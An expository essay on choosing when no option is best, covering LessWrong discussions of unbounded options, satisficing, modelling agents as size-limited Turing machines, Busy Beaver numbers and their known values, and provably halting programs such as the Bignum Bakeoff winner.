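# Choosing among unbounded options: the agent as a Turing machine and the agent as a probability distribution

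## Choosing when every option can be beaten

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. The standard method assigns every outcome a number, called its utility, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and recommends the option with the highest utility. This works only if at least one option is unbeaten, which is always true of a finite set of options, but in an infinite set every option may be worse than some other.

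An agent in that position still does something, and there are at least two ways to model what it does. One treats the choice as the output of a computer program, which has to stop running before the agent can act. The other treats the choice as a random draw whose odds the agent sets. Both came up in a short exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, after Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a PhD student in computer science, posted the question *Utility functions without a maximum*.

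### The question and the exchange

Sudhir's agent must pick a number t that is greater than 0 and at most 1. Its utility is t if t is below 1, and 0 if t is exactly 1. For any t below 1, the number halfway between t and 1 has higher utility, and t = 1 has the lowest utility of all. So the utilities have no maximum. Their supremum, the least number that no option's utility exceeds, is 1, but no option reaches it. A theorem of elementary calculus guarantees a maximum for any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval, but this function is discontinuous because the utilities rise towards 1 and then drop to 0 at t = 1.

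The jump makes sense if t represents a date. Suppose the agent has a resource it can spend only once, the payoff grows the longer it waits, and never spending it yields nothing. A wait of s years corresponds to t = s/(1 + s), which fits all of future time into the interval, with t = 1 standing for "never". Every finite wait is then worse than a slightly longer one, but waiting forever is the worst option.

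Several people in the thread tried to avoid the problem. One pointed out that economists ordinarily get a finite answer because costs rise while each further unit of a good adds less. Another said that the universe is finite and the agent always runs some risk of not reaching the later date, so an ordinary expected-utility calculation should settle the matter. (Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) But a reply pointed out that this risk need not produce a best option. If the chance of surviving to date t is e^(−t) and the payoff at t is e^(2t), a plan to wait until t has an expected utility of e^(−t) × e^(2t) = e^t, which still grows without limit. A hard deadline would restore a best option, but accumulating risk does not if the payoff grows faster than the chance of survival shrinks.

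Sudhir had also considered that perhaps no agent can have a utility function with no maximum, since the agent will do something, and whatever it does reveals what it wanted. This didn't satisfy him, because it seemed difficult to him to hard-code a utility function that always has a maximum without making the agent stupid.

The answer that started the exchange was to pick a Turing machine that the agent believes will halt, but only after a very long time, and to spend the resource when it halts. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's model of a computer, a finite list of instructions for a step-by-step computation with unlimited memory. It halts if it finishes after finitely many steps, and some machines never do. The machine's running time determines when the agent spends the resource. No halting machine of a given size can run longer than a limit called the Busy Beaver bound. If the machine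 never halts, the agent never spends the resource and gets 0.

A sceptical reply asked whether modelling the agent as a Turing machine was any different from applying a probability distribution to the set of actions. A probability distribution gives each option a chance, with the chances adding up to 1, and a random draw then picks one. The defence of the Turing machine was that any number an AI outputs must be computable, so an AI that tries to output the largest number it can is playing "name the largest computable number". To do well, it needs a long computation that it can be fairly sure will halt. This explains why programs matter to a machine, but not what a distribution would lack.

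In both proposals, the agent chooses a strategy rather than an option. An option is something the agent can end up doing, such as spending the resource in year 40. A strategy is a rule for selecting an option, such as "run this program and spend when it stops" or "toss a coin every year and spend on the first tails". A strategy can fail to produce any of the options the agent hoped for, as happens when the program runs forever.

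### Unbounded utility is not to blame

The problem does not depend on utility growing without limit, as a pair of cases in Stuart Armstrong's *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, a LessWrong post from around 2013, shows. In one, an immortal agent tells Omega, the stock all-powerful being of such thought experiments, any natural number and receives that much utility. Omega also compensates the agent for the time and trouble of choosing and specifying the number. Whatever number the agent names, a higher one would have given it more utility.

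In the companion case, the agent names any real number r greater than 0 and receives 1 − r. Every payoff is less than 1, but for any r the agent names, r/2 would have been better, so again there is no best choice. Armstrong concludes that the paradox comes from "unbounded options", not from unbounded utility, provided that the set of possible utilities has no maximum. This condition is needed because if the agent could also name r = 0, it would still have infinitely many options, but r = 0 would be the best.

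A commenter objected that Omega's refund comes close to reintroducing unbounded utility. This seems right, because a very small r takes many digits to write, so if writing digits is tiresome, the compensation has to grow without limit as r shrinks. The commenter suggested assuming instead that naming a number takes no effort, and the case works just as well under that assumption.

The comments under Armstrong's post also contain a version with only two outcomes. The agent names a number n, goes to Hell with probability 1/n and goes to Heaven otherwise. If Hell has utility 0 and Heaven has utility 1, naming n has expected utility 1 − 1/n, so every n is worse than n + 1. DanielVarga replied that an agent with finitely many levels of utility will eventually stop caring about the difference between a tiny probability of Hell and a tinier one. Paul Crowley answered that such an agent would have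 finitely many levels of *expected* utility, which violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which preferences among gambles amount to maximising expected utility. So even an agent that distinguishes only two outcomes can face a choice without a best option, if it cares about every difference in probability, however small.

The problem does not require gambles either. Critics of unbounded utility had long relied on the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with an infinite expected payoff. In *Lotteries and Menus* (1976; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1977), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley argued that the logical challenge to unbounded utility arises just as well when an agent picks from a menu of ranked outcomes without a lottery. He illustrated this with a game called "Blank Check". Bounding utility in response to this challenge would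 not give every menu a best item, as the 1 − r case shows.

### Is any choice rational?

casebash (2016), in *The Number Choosing Game*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post, drew the most drastic conclusion: no agent in such a situation can be perfectly rational. The argument starts from a definition of perfect rationality, roughly, as the ability to maximise utility. An agent that names x + 1 is then more rational than one that names x and behaves identically everywhere else. No number exceeds every other, so the agents form an endless series of increasing rationality with nobody at the top. The same holds if the agent may name any number below 100 but not 100 itself. The claim is about a hypothetical world in which speaking costs nothing, and casebash concedes that in ours, where a speaker may die in mid-number, there is an optimal point at which to stop.

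In another of casebash's games, the agent begins with 100 units of utility and may flip a coin as often as it likes. Heads triples its utility, and tails reduces it to zero. A plan of n flips has an expected utility of 100 × (3/2)^n, so adding another flip always raises it. With ten flips the expected utility is about 5,767, though the agent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having anything left. An agent that commits to flipping forever ends with nothing with probability 1.

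Most of the objections were to the definition of rationality. The commenter dxu argued that a utility maximiser cannot exist in a world without a maximum utility, just as an unstoppable force cannot exist in a world with an immovable object, so an argument that equates being rational with maximising begs the question. gjm saw no reason to define "rational" as always taking the optimal action, but casebash thought it reasonable to call an agent perfectly rational only if no other agent is more rational.

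I don't think it matters much which definition of "rational" we use. An agent also can't be faulted for failing to pick the best option when there isn't one, if we accept the old principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. But under any definition, some decision problems have no best option, and the follow-up post, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, draws the modest but useful lesson that the question "What would a utility maximiser do?" does not always have an answer. Economists and game theorists routinely assume perfectly rational agents, which is justified when there are finitely many options and each has a finite utility. In other cases, they need to prove that a best option exists.

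gjm's own position was that one can still rank the options: one course of action can be more rational than another even where none is most rational. This is surely correct as far as it goes. Naming a million beats naming two. Nisan, commenting on Armstrong's post, took a cheerful view of the same fact and compared life to an infinitely tall glass, which one may call mostly empty but which also holds as much water as one likes. The weakness of a ranking with no top is that it gives the agent nowhere to stop. Whatever number the agent is about to name, another ranks higher, and an agent that keeps trading up never names anything. In the waiting problem that is the worst result available.

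Vaniver found the puzzle unremarkable. Linear programming, a technique for maximising a weighted sum of quantities under linear constraints, has three possible results: the constraints contradict each other, the solver finds an optimum, or the problem is unbounded. Vaniver put the number-choosing game in the third category, since it amounts to maximising x subject to x > 0, as casebash agreed. Vaniver's response was to mark it unsolvable, note the reason and move on. Vaniver meant this to cover the game with numbers below 100 too, but there the parallel is looser. The constraints of a linear programme include their own boundaries, so a feasible programme with a bounded objective always has an optimum. The game below 100 is bounded but has no optimum, because 100 itself is excluded.

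Silver_Swift objected that even if the agent marks the problem unsolvable, it still has to pick a number. Richard_Kennaway replied that it need not pick any, because the situation is not real. That is a fair answer if the problem is only a puzzle, since nobody is worse off for declining to solve an equation. It is a poor answer for an agent that faces the decision, because declining to set a date for spending its resource is in effect choosing "never", which has utility 0. The maximisation problem does have no solution, but knowing this doesn't help the agent choose.

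### Good enough

People who face hard choices often stop at something acceptable. The economist Herbert Simon named this satisficing in the 1950s. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) describes a chooser who discovers and evaluates options one after another and stops at the first that meets an aspiration level, the standard for what is satisfactory. Simon also allowed for a limit on how many options the chooser will examine, and for changes to the aspiration level or the limit when satisfactory options prove hard or easy to find.

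Satisficing seems well suited to John Pollock's problem of when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which comes from a 1983 article in the philosophy journal *Noûs* excerpted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). EverBetter Wine improves forever, whereas ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad. A maximiser never drinks it, because on every date it would be better to wait until tomorrow. A satisficer decides how good the wine needs to be and opens the bottle when it reaches that quality.

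The procedure is useful because it ends. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) studies computable rules for choosing from an infinite sequence of alternatives, including a satisficing rule that uses a ranking, a threshold and a limited attention span. When the threshold is the top-ranked alternative, the rule chooses the best item within the attention span. The games here have no top-ranked alternative, so the threshold must be set lower, and its level affects when the search stops. An agent that tries r = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with a threshold utility of 0.99, stops at r = 1/128. If the threshold is 1, the supremum, the agent searches forever unless its attention span is limited.

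Simon's reason for satisficing, however, does not apply to Armstrong's games. People satisfice because searching and calculating use up limited resources. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) illustrates this with a chooser who draws options at random and keeps the best. The expected value of the best option rises with every draw, but when each draw subtracts 0.02, the net value peaks at 35 draws in the worked example. Stopping there is ordinary maximising with the deductions included. In Armstrong's games, the agent knows every option in advance and no deduction applies to any of them, so nothing offsets the gain from choosing a better one.

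A defender of satisficing therefore needs the stronger view of the philosopher Michael Slote, who argued in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) that a person can rationally turn down something better, even when taking it has no downside, because what he already has is enough. This view faces a dilemma about what "enough" means. If the agent wants nothing beyond a certain point, its utility stops rising there, so the options have a maximum and the problem has changed. If its utility is still rising, it is giving up something it wants in exchange for nothing. *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* makes this second objection to anyone who says that a rational agent may have wanted only a million, since utility measures what the agent wants and the agent therefore wants more of it by definition. The post also gives an example in which the number named goes to relieving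 suffering, and an agent that stopped at some vast figure learns of a planet of tortured people it could have rescued by adding a little to the end of the number.

The other difficulty is arbitrariness. An agent offered a choice between 999 units of utility and a million would be irrational to take 999. It is unclear why taking 999 should become rational when the menu also contains every larger number. If 999 is acceptable, so is 1. The same post points out that no objective standard determines which numbers are "reasonably large", so requiring the agent to name one would still be arbitrary. Suppose the agent starts the game with a loss of a million units. If it names 1, it is left with a loss of 999,999 that it could have avoided by naming a larger number, with no downside.

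An agent with a fixed stopping point also behaves oddly in trade. If it always names X, it will refuse to pay more than X for a chance to play, even though it could cover any price by naming a bigger number. The agent could avoid this by paying any price P and then naming X + P, but the number it names would then depend on a past payment that doesn't affect how much any number is worth.

None of this quite refutes Slote. In ordinary life, the person who settles for less passes over an available best option. In these games, every choice passes over something better that was just as easy to choose, so passing over something better cannot by itself make a choice irrational, unless every choice is irrational. The satisficer's position is strongest as a claim that the agent may stop somewhere, and much weaker as advice about where to stop.

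### A small margin

When the utilities have a finite supremum, the agent can be less arbitrary. It fixes a small margin ε and accepts any option whose utility lies within ε of the supremum. In the 1 − r game, any r up to ε qualifies. One reply in *Utility functions without a maximum* similarly recommends restricting t to the interval from 0 to 1 − ε, which makes t = 1 − ε the best choice. The respondent admitted that this might not be the most satisfying answer. Choosing ε raises the original problem again, because if greater precision carries no penalty, a smaller ε is always better.

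The agent is still guaranteed that no other option could have improved on its choice by more than ε. If ε is small compared with anything else the agent cares about, it has little reason to worry about the difference. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed naming the reciprocal of an unimaginably large number, collecting practically one full unit of utility, and moving on.

When the agent can name any number and receive that much utility, there is no finite supremum to get close to. Andreas_Giger suggested in the same discussion that one can get arbitrarily close to a solution even where none exists. casebash replied that one cannot, because any number, however high, is "still infinitely far away". The agent can't get proportionally close either. If it names a billion, other options give a billion times as much utility, and the same is true of any other number it could name.

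Rescaling the agent's utilities so that naming n is worth 1 − 1/n would keep the options in the same order and make the supremum 1. This would be legitimate if utility represented only the order of the options, and the number-naming game would then be the 1 − r game with r = 1/n. But an expected-utility maximiser's utilities also determine its preferences between gambles. On the original scale, a coin toss between naming 1 and naming 5 is worth 3, the same as naming 3 for certain. On the new scale, the toss is worth 0.4 and naming 3 is worth about 0.67. The rescaled agent therefore has different preferences, and coming within a margin of its supremum doesn't solve the original agent's problem.

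In both companion cases, the options have a clear order but none is best. When utility is bounded, the agent can make the amount it forgoes as small as it likes, but when utility is unbounded, it forgoes an unlimited amount whatever number it names. In the unbounded case, neither the payoffs nor their order gives the agent a reason to stop at one number rather than another.

Armstrong looks for the reason in the agent instead. A physical agent that thinks for an hour can consider only finitely many plans. It can estimate the expected utility of each, and a finite set of estimates has a highest value. Andreas_Giger objected that for any such agent one can trivially construct another that does better, so looking for limits in storage or computing power avoids the real problem. This is true of the mathematical problem, but an agent that has to answer Omega can choose only among its own plans,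 and what those plans can achieve depends on what the agent can compute.

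## The choice as a program that must halt

Suppose the agent's choice is whatever a Turing machine outputs when it halts, and the agent can only use machines up to a certain size. The agent then has a best choice, even though the option set has no maximum, because there are only finitely many such machines and they can produce only finitely many options.

### A finite menu

A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. The tape starts blank, with a 0 in every cell. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and at each step it reads one cell. A table of rules specifies, based on the current state and the symbol read, what to write in the cell, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. If the table has no rule for that combination of state and symbol, the machine halts.

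Consider a machine with two states, A and B. In state A, it writes a 1 and switches to B, moving right if the cell held a 0 and left if it held a 1. In state B, if it reads a 0, it writes a 1, moves left and switches to A. If it reads a 1 in state B, it has no rule to follow, so it halts. From a blank tape, this machine fills four cells with 1s and halts on its sixth step.

A machine with n states has room for 2n rules. Each rule is either missing or one of 4n possibilities (two symbols to write, two directions and n next states), so there are (4n + 1)^(2n) machines, or 25 with one state and 6,561 with two. Each machine either halts eventually or runs forever, even if nobody knows which. The number that halt is finite, and at least one does, because a machine with no rules halts at once. So there is a longest running time among the machines that halt, and a largest number of 1s left on the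 tape.

In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver game, a search for the record machines. BB(n) is the longest running time of any n-state machine that halts. Some authors instead use BB(n) for the largest output, the most 1s that a halting n-state machine leaves on its tape.

The two-state machine above holds both records, so an agent limited to two states can wait at most six steps before it spends its resource. If it names a number by leaving that many 1s on the tape, the highest number it can name is 4. In the game with payoff 1 − r, it can set r to one over the number of 1s and get 0.75. With five states the largest output is 4,098, which gives a payoff of about 0.9998. The agent can also choose machines that never halt, but their payoff is zero. A finite list of payoffs has a highest entry, so the agent has a best choice among the programs it can use, even though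 larger numbers exist that none of those programs can produce.

Size can also mean a program's length in bits. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) point out in *At the Limits of Computability* that one can ask, in any general-purpose programming language, for the largest number that a halting program of n bits can generate. The answer depends on the language. If a language has a one-word command for printing a trillion, a very short program can print a trillion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* (2016), gives this as his main reason for sticking with Turing machines, since nobody can suspect that they were designed to make programs small. The dependence is limited, though, because a program in one language can include a translator for another, which adds only the translator's length. An agent with a size limit has a best choice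 in every language, but which choice is best depends on the language.

### Why no program computes the bound

Knowing that a best choice exists is not much use to the agent unless it can find that choice, and there is no general method for finding it. To prove this, let BB(n) be the largest output of any halting program of at most n bits, and let f be any function that a program can compute.

For each n, consider the program that contains the number n, computes f(n), adds 1 and outputs the result. Its instructions are the same for every n, so they take up a fixed number of bits, and writing n takes about log₂ n more. If the instructions take 10,000 bits, the program for n = 20,000 is about 10,015 bits long. That is under 20,000 bits, so BB(20,000) is at least as large as the program's output, f(20,000) + 1. The same holds for every larger n, since log₂ n grows much more slowly than n.

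So for every computable function f, BB(n) is eventually greater than f(n). If BB were computable, it would eventually have to be greater than itself, so no program computes BB(n) for every n. For the same reason, BB has no computable upper bound, so an agent can't even calculate, for each size n, a number guaranteed to be at least BB(n).

Anyone who knew the maximum running time BB(n) could find out whether an n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) + 1 steps. If it were still going, it would never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can sort all machines into those that halt and those that don't, which gives another proof that no program can compute these running times. Conversely, anyone who knew which n-state machines halt could find BB(n) by running those machines and noting the longest time.

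This is a statement about all n at once. Any single value is a definite number, and a program that prints 107 does compute BB(4). Mathematicians can prove individual values, but only finitely many from any fixed set of axioms. Aaronson explains this with a machine that works through the consequences of ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds a contradiction. If this machine has k states, a proof in ZF of the value of BB(k) would also settle whether the machine runs forever. ZF would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem unless ZF is inconsistent. Aaronson's student Adam Yedidia built a 7,918-state machine that the usual axioms cannot prove to run forever, assuming they are consistent. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure for ZF at 748 states,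 with smaller machines awaiting verification.

### The known values

To prove that BB(n) equals some number, one must find an n-state machine that halts after exactly that many steps, and then show that every other n-state machine either halts by then or never halts. Mathematicians have done this for n up to 5.

| States | Possible machines | BB(n), in steps | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | Radó, 1962 |
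| 2 | 6,561 | 6 | Radó, 1962 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 | Lin and Radó, 1965 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 | Brady, 1983 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 | Busy Beaver Challenge, 2024 |
| 6 | about 6 × 10^16 | more than 2↑↑↑5 | none |

Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady solved it, partly by reading long printouts of what the last undecided machines had done until he was satisfied that none would stop. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would prove the five-state value.

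The likely answer was already known by then. A two-day competition at the University of Dortmund in 1983 had produced a five-state machine that halts after 134,467 steps, and in 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870. No one found a machine that ran longer before halting, or could prove that none existed. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that, by his account, left only 43 five-state machines undecided. Others had trouble checking the claim because the program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal.

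In 2022 Tristan Stérin, then a graduate student, founded the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration whose members mostly had no academic affiliation. Two years later a pseudonymous contributor, mxdys, released a complete proof for Coq, software that checks every step of a formal argument. As Blanchard and colleagues describe it, the proof starts with a machine that has no rules, runs it until it needs a rule, and creates a new machine for each rule that could be supplied, keeping only one of any machines that differ only in the names of their states. It then does the same with each new machine. This reduces 16.7 trillion machines to 181,385,789. Automatic procedures settle all but 13 of those, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 runs for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop. In July 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly report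 on this research, Marcelo Fornet used the AI system Claude to translate nearly all of the proof into Lean, another proof checker, and the last missing piece followed on 25 July.

The six-state value is far larger. The record in 2007 was a running time of nearly 3,000 digits, and in 2010 Pavel Kropitz raised it to more than 30,000 digits. Since 2022 the records have required a special notation, in which 10↑↑3 means a tower of three tens, 10^(10^10), or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that in June 2025 mxdys announced a machine whose running time is a tower of more than ten million tens, and nine days later one that runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. The number 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the second machine still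 held the record in late October 2026, when 608 six-state machines remained undecided, counting equivalent machines as one.

Some of these machines may stay undecided for a long time. Whether the best known, Antihydra, halts is a question about arithmetic. A sequence starts at 8, and each number x is followed by 3x/2 if x is even and (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. Antihydra halts if the sequence has, at any point, produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Nobody knows whether this happens, and the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a similar rule. Dos Santos and colleagues used an AI system built on Google's Gemini to reduce the halting of eleven more six-state machines to similar questions, but could not answer them.

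So an agent limited to six states has a best program, but nobody knows which one it is, even though its rule table has only twelve entries.

### An agent with fixed memory

These running times depend on the endless tape. If a physical agent has at most n bits of memory, counting everything about it that affects what it does next, it can be in at most 2^n states. If it is also deterministic and receives no new information, each state determines the next. After 2^n steps without halting, it must have repeated a state, and from then on it will loop forever. It therefore halts within about 2^n steps or not at all.

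With ten bits the limit is 1,024 steps. With 100 bits it is 2^100 steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second but is still far smaller than BB(6). A Turing machine that halts can't repeat an arrangement either, so it needs a long tape to run for a long time. The six-state record holder needs at least roughly as many cells as the logarithm of its running time. Taking the logarithm of a tower of 2s removes only one level, so the number of cells is also too large to write out in ordinary digits.

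The fixed-memory limit is also easy to calculate, and an agent can come close to it by using its spare memory as a binary counter and stopping when every bit is 1. The uncomputable Busy Beaver bound applies when the agent's program has a fixed size but its working memory is unlimited.

### Armstrong's argument

In *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, Stuart Armstrong applies this kind of reasoning to an offer from God. Someone who has died can spend a day in Hell now and receive two days in Heaven later, followed by an eternity in Purgatory, which is exactly midway between the two. At the end of that day, God makes the same offer again. Another day in Hell is always worth it because it adds two days in Heaven, but anyone who accepts every time spends eternity in Hell.

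An agent with an hour to think about the offer can consider only finitely many plans, so it chooses among those rather than among infinitely many departure dates. It might resolve to accept until day N, reject everything, accept today and hope that something turns up, or postpone the decision for another hour. If the agent is deterministic, what it decides now and its character together determine how long it will stay, so it can assign an expected utility to each plan.

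The estimates depend on what the agent knows about itself. If it has no self-discipline and will do tomorrow whatever it did today, it will stay in Hell forever unless it leaves immediately. If it reliably keeps its resolutions, it can pick a large N and expect to leave on day N. The agent need not be deterministic, because expected utility already allows for chance in its behaviour. Armstrong does assume naturalism, the view that the decision comes from a process that obeys the laws of physics.

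The hour is the weakest part of the argument. Armstrong admits that its length is a matter of convenience, and that if the agent thinks in steps of one second, "think some more" will nearly always be the best option. But an agent that always chooses to think some more never leaves Hell. A finite menu ensures that the agent has a best option each time it chooses, without ensuring that it ever stops thinking.

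Armstrong's more formal version avoids this by comparing policies, which are complete rules for when to accept and when to leave. One policy is to count the days and leave on losing count. Another is to work out the Busy Beaver number for a machine like the agent and leave shortly before that day. Because the agent's mind is limited, there is a best policy it can carry out. Simpler policies earn less, and the agent would bungle more complicated ones, usually by never leaving. Agents with more memory or better methods have higher limits. Armstrong concludes that the problem is really "an infinite agent scenario", with infinitely many possible agents, each with its own maximum.

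This is compatible with casebash's conclusion from the same endless series of agents, because each agent can have a best policy even though the series has no best agent.

Armstrong describes the Busy Beaver number as the longest that a "finite-state agent" can last without falling into a loop, and calls such numbers "extremely uncomputable". This conflates two limits. An agent with only finitely many states has the 2^n limit, which is computable. The uncomputable limit applies to an agent with a finite program and unlimited paper. Armstrong's closing advice is to endure as many days as the largest integer one can compute and store. This fits the agent without the paper, because that agent runs out of storage first.

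### Selecting a program or being one

Armstrong writes of an agent "choosing among the different agents that you could be". This phrase does not make clear whether the agent is separate from the programs it chooses among or is one of them.

If the agent picks a program, the Busy Beaver bound describes the best program available, but the agent still has to find it. An agent that could always do so, however many programs it had to choose from, could compute the Busy Beaver function, which no ordinary program can do. The model leaves out the agent that does the picking, which would need abilities that nothing in the model has.

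Suppose the agent is a program of 10,000 bits that looks over a menu of million-bit programs, picks one and runs it. The picking and running together form a single program, which contains the agent's 10,000 bits, about 20 bits to state the size of the menu, and a fixed amount of extra code to run whatever the agent picks. Its output can't exceed the Busy Beaver bound for a program of that total length, however good the million-bit programs are. What the agent can achieve is therefore limited mainly by its own size, since stating the size of the menu adds so few bits.

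If the agent is a program, the bound describes how well the best agent of its size would do. Most agents of that size will do far worse. It seems odd to tell an agent to be the best program of its length, since it is already a particular program. The advice makes more sense for a designer who is deciding which program to write. The agent can still deliberate, because its code can include searching, planning and comparing, but that code counts towards its size.

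The model's answer is clearest on this second reading. It explains why a given agent will name a particular number even though every number can be beaten, but it doesn't give the agent a method for naming the best number it could.

### Larger agents and bigger computers

Andreas_Giger's complaint that one can always construct an agent that does better applies more strongly to a designer than to the agent, because the agent can't choose what only a larger agent could do. But a designer who is free to build an agent of any size, with no penalty for size, faces the original problem again and must choose n instead of the number to be named. For every size, there is a larger one with a higher limit.

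The reply is that the designer is limited too. If the designer is a program, then designing the agent and running it make up one program, just as picking and running did. Its output can't exceed the bound for a program the size of the designer plus a small amount of extra code. The same is true of whoever designed the designer. One can still imagine a larger designer at the start of the chain, so Andreas_Giger is right that, mathematically, the limits themselves have no limit. But in the model, no particular agent in the chain has all of these options. That seems enough for an agent that has to give an answer, though it doesn't help someone who wants to know which number is best.

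A more practical objection is that the agent could use its time to build a bigger computer. Armstrong anticipates this by tying the maximum to the Busy Beaver number only if the agents gain no further resources while they are in Hell. But the effect depends on the kind of resource. Extra memory doesn't change the Busy Beaver bound, which already assumes an endless tape. It does raise the fixed-memory limit, which doubles with every added bit and would disappear if the agent could keep adding bits. If a program builds an enormous computer, writes a much longer program and runs it there, the Busy Beaver bound for the original program's length still covers the result, because the original program brought it all about.

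The agent can exceed that bound only with information it could not have computed itself. A list of the longest-running programs that halt would help, but a calendar would not, because the program could have counted the days. One of Armstrong's commenters suggested asking God what policy He would adopt in the agent's place, and a truthful answer might help more than any amount of hardware. Coin tosses are another outside source, but they need separate treatment because they make the choice random. If useful information kept arriving forever, the agent's options would again have no maximum, so the model must limit what the agent can learn as well as its initial size.

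### Beings that can solve the halting problem

Armstrong argues that an agent that could tell which programs halt would be worse off than one that couldn't. God, or anything else capable of hypercomputation (computing what no Turing machine can), has infinitely many options rather than finitely many policies, and so has no solution.

Suppose a being has a device that can determine whether any given Turing machine halts. It can then find BB(n) for any n by identifying which n-state machines halt, running them, and noting the longest running time. It could wait BB(6) steps, but it could also wait BB(7) or BB(1,000). Solving the halting problem lets it reach larger and larger numbers, but it still has no reason to stop at any one of them.

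But Armstrong's conclusion doesn't hold for every such being. If a being's plan must be a program of at most n bits, which may consult the device, then it has a best choice for the same reason that an ordinary agent does: there are finitely many such programs, and among those that halt, one has the largest output. Like an ordinary agent, it can't compute that choice for every n, because the proof given earlier still works if every program in it may use the device. God has no best choice because there is no limit on the length of His plans. An agent with an ordinary computer would also have no best choice if it could begin with a program of any length.

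A best choice therefore exists only if the agent is finite, whether or not it can solve the halting problem. For an ordinary agent with plenty of paper, Armstrong suggests replacing the Busy Beaver number with a very fast-growing computable function, such as the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows a tower of powers of any fixed height. This is a sensible fallback, but BB(n) exceeds any computable function for every sufficiently large n, so a well-informed agent could have stayed longer. Before trying a more ambitious program, the agent needs some reason to believe that the program will halt, because if it doesn't, the agent stays in Hell forever.

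## Knowing which programs halt

An agent that cannot compute its best program can still look for a good one if it has some reason to think that the program will halt. It might have a proof, which is conclusive for anyone who trusts its axioms. Without a proof, it might have a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that the program will halt, which it can weigh against the length of the wait.

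### Programs that provably halt

Often the way a program is written guarantees that it halts. A loop that repeats a fixed number of times must end if each repetition ends, and nested loops of this kind soon produce enormous numbers. Let f₁(n) = 2n, and let each later function apply the previous one n times, starting from n. Then f₂(n) = n × 2^n, so f₂(3) = 24. To get f₃(3), apply f₂ three times: 3 becomes 24, 24 becomes 402,653,184, which becomes a number with about 121 million digits. Every function in the series halts on every input. So does the function that takes n and computes fₙ(n), which eventually outgrows each of them. Logicians call this function f_ω and extend the series from there, using infinite numbers called ordinals as labels, to form the fast-growing hierarchy.

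The axioms determine how far up the hierarchy one can prove that the functions halt. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is enough for every level below an ordinal called ε₀. Goodstein sequences give an example of something it cannot prove. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The next term comes from replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1, the term after that from replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps to reach 0 has about 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. Set theory can, so an agent that accepts set theory has a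 guarantee that every sequence ends, which an agent relying on Peano arithmetic alone lacks.

Peano arithmetic can still prove that the sequence starting from 4 ends, because writing out the whole sequence is a proof. Similarly, a complete record of any halting program's run proves that the program halts, so requiring a proof excludes no halting programs if proofs can be any length. But a proof as long as the run doesn't help an agent decide whether to start the run. A stronger theory is useful because it can have short proofs about long runs.

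### The Bignum Bakeoff

In December 2001 David Moews, of the University of Connecticut, ran a contest called the Bignum Bakeoff on two internet newsgroups, one about the programming language C and one about mathematics. Entrants tried to write a C program of at most 512 characters that would output the largest number on an imaginary computer with unlimited memory. In a follow-up message, *Contest*, Moews (2001) allowed everybody to enter as often as they wished.

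Ralph Loader won by searching a language in which every program halts. A program that instead ran every C program of a given length and kept the largest output would get stuck on the first one that never halted. The language Loader searched was the calculus of constructions, which Coquand and Huet (1988) presented in *The Calculus of Constructions* as a formalism for constructive proofs. Each proof in the calculus is also a program, and the proposition it proves is the program's type, which specifies what the program accepts and returns. Logicians have proved that every program that obeys the typing rules halts. The calculus cannot express every function that halts on all inputs, but it can express many that grow too fast for Peano arithmetic to prove that they halt.

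According to Googology Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia of large numbers, Loader fitted a type checker, an interpreter and a proof search for the calculus into his entry. Its main function, D(k), uses the binary digits of k to choose which rules of inference to apply. It does the same for every number below k, evaluates the programs it derives, and packs all the results into one number. The packing itself makes the numbers grow, because it turns a pair y and x into (2y + 1) × 2^x. D(0) is already about 8.6 × 10^18. The entry outputs D(D(D(D(D(99))))), so each search's result determines how far the next one goes.

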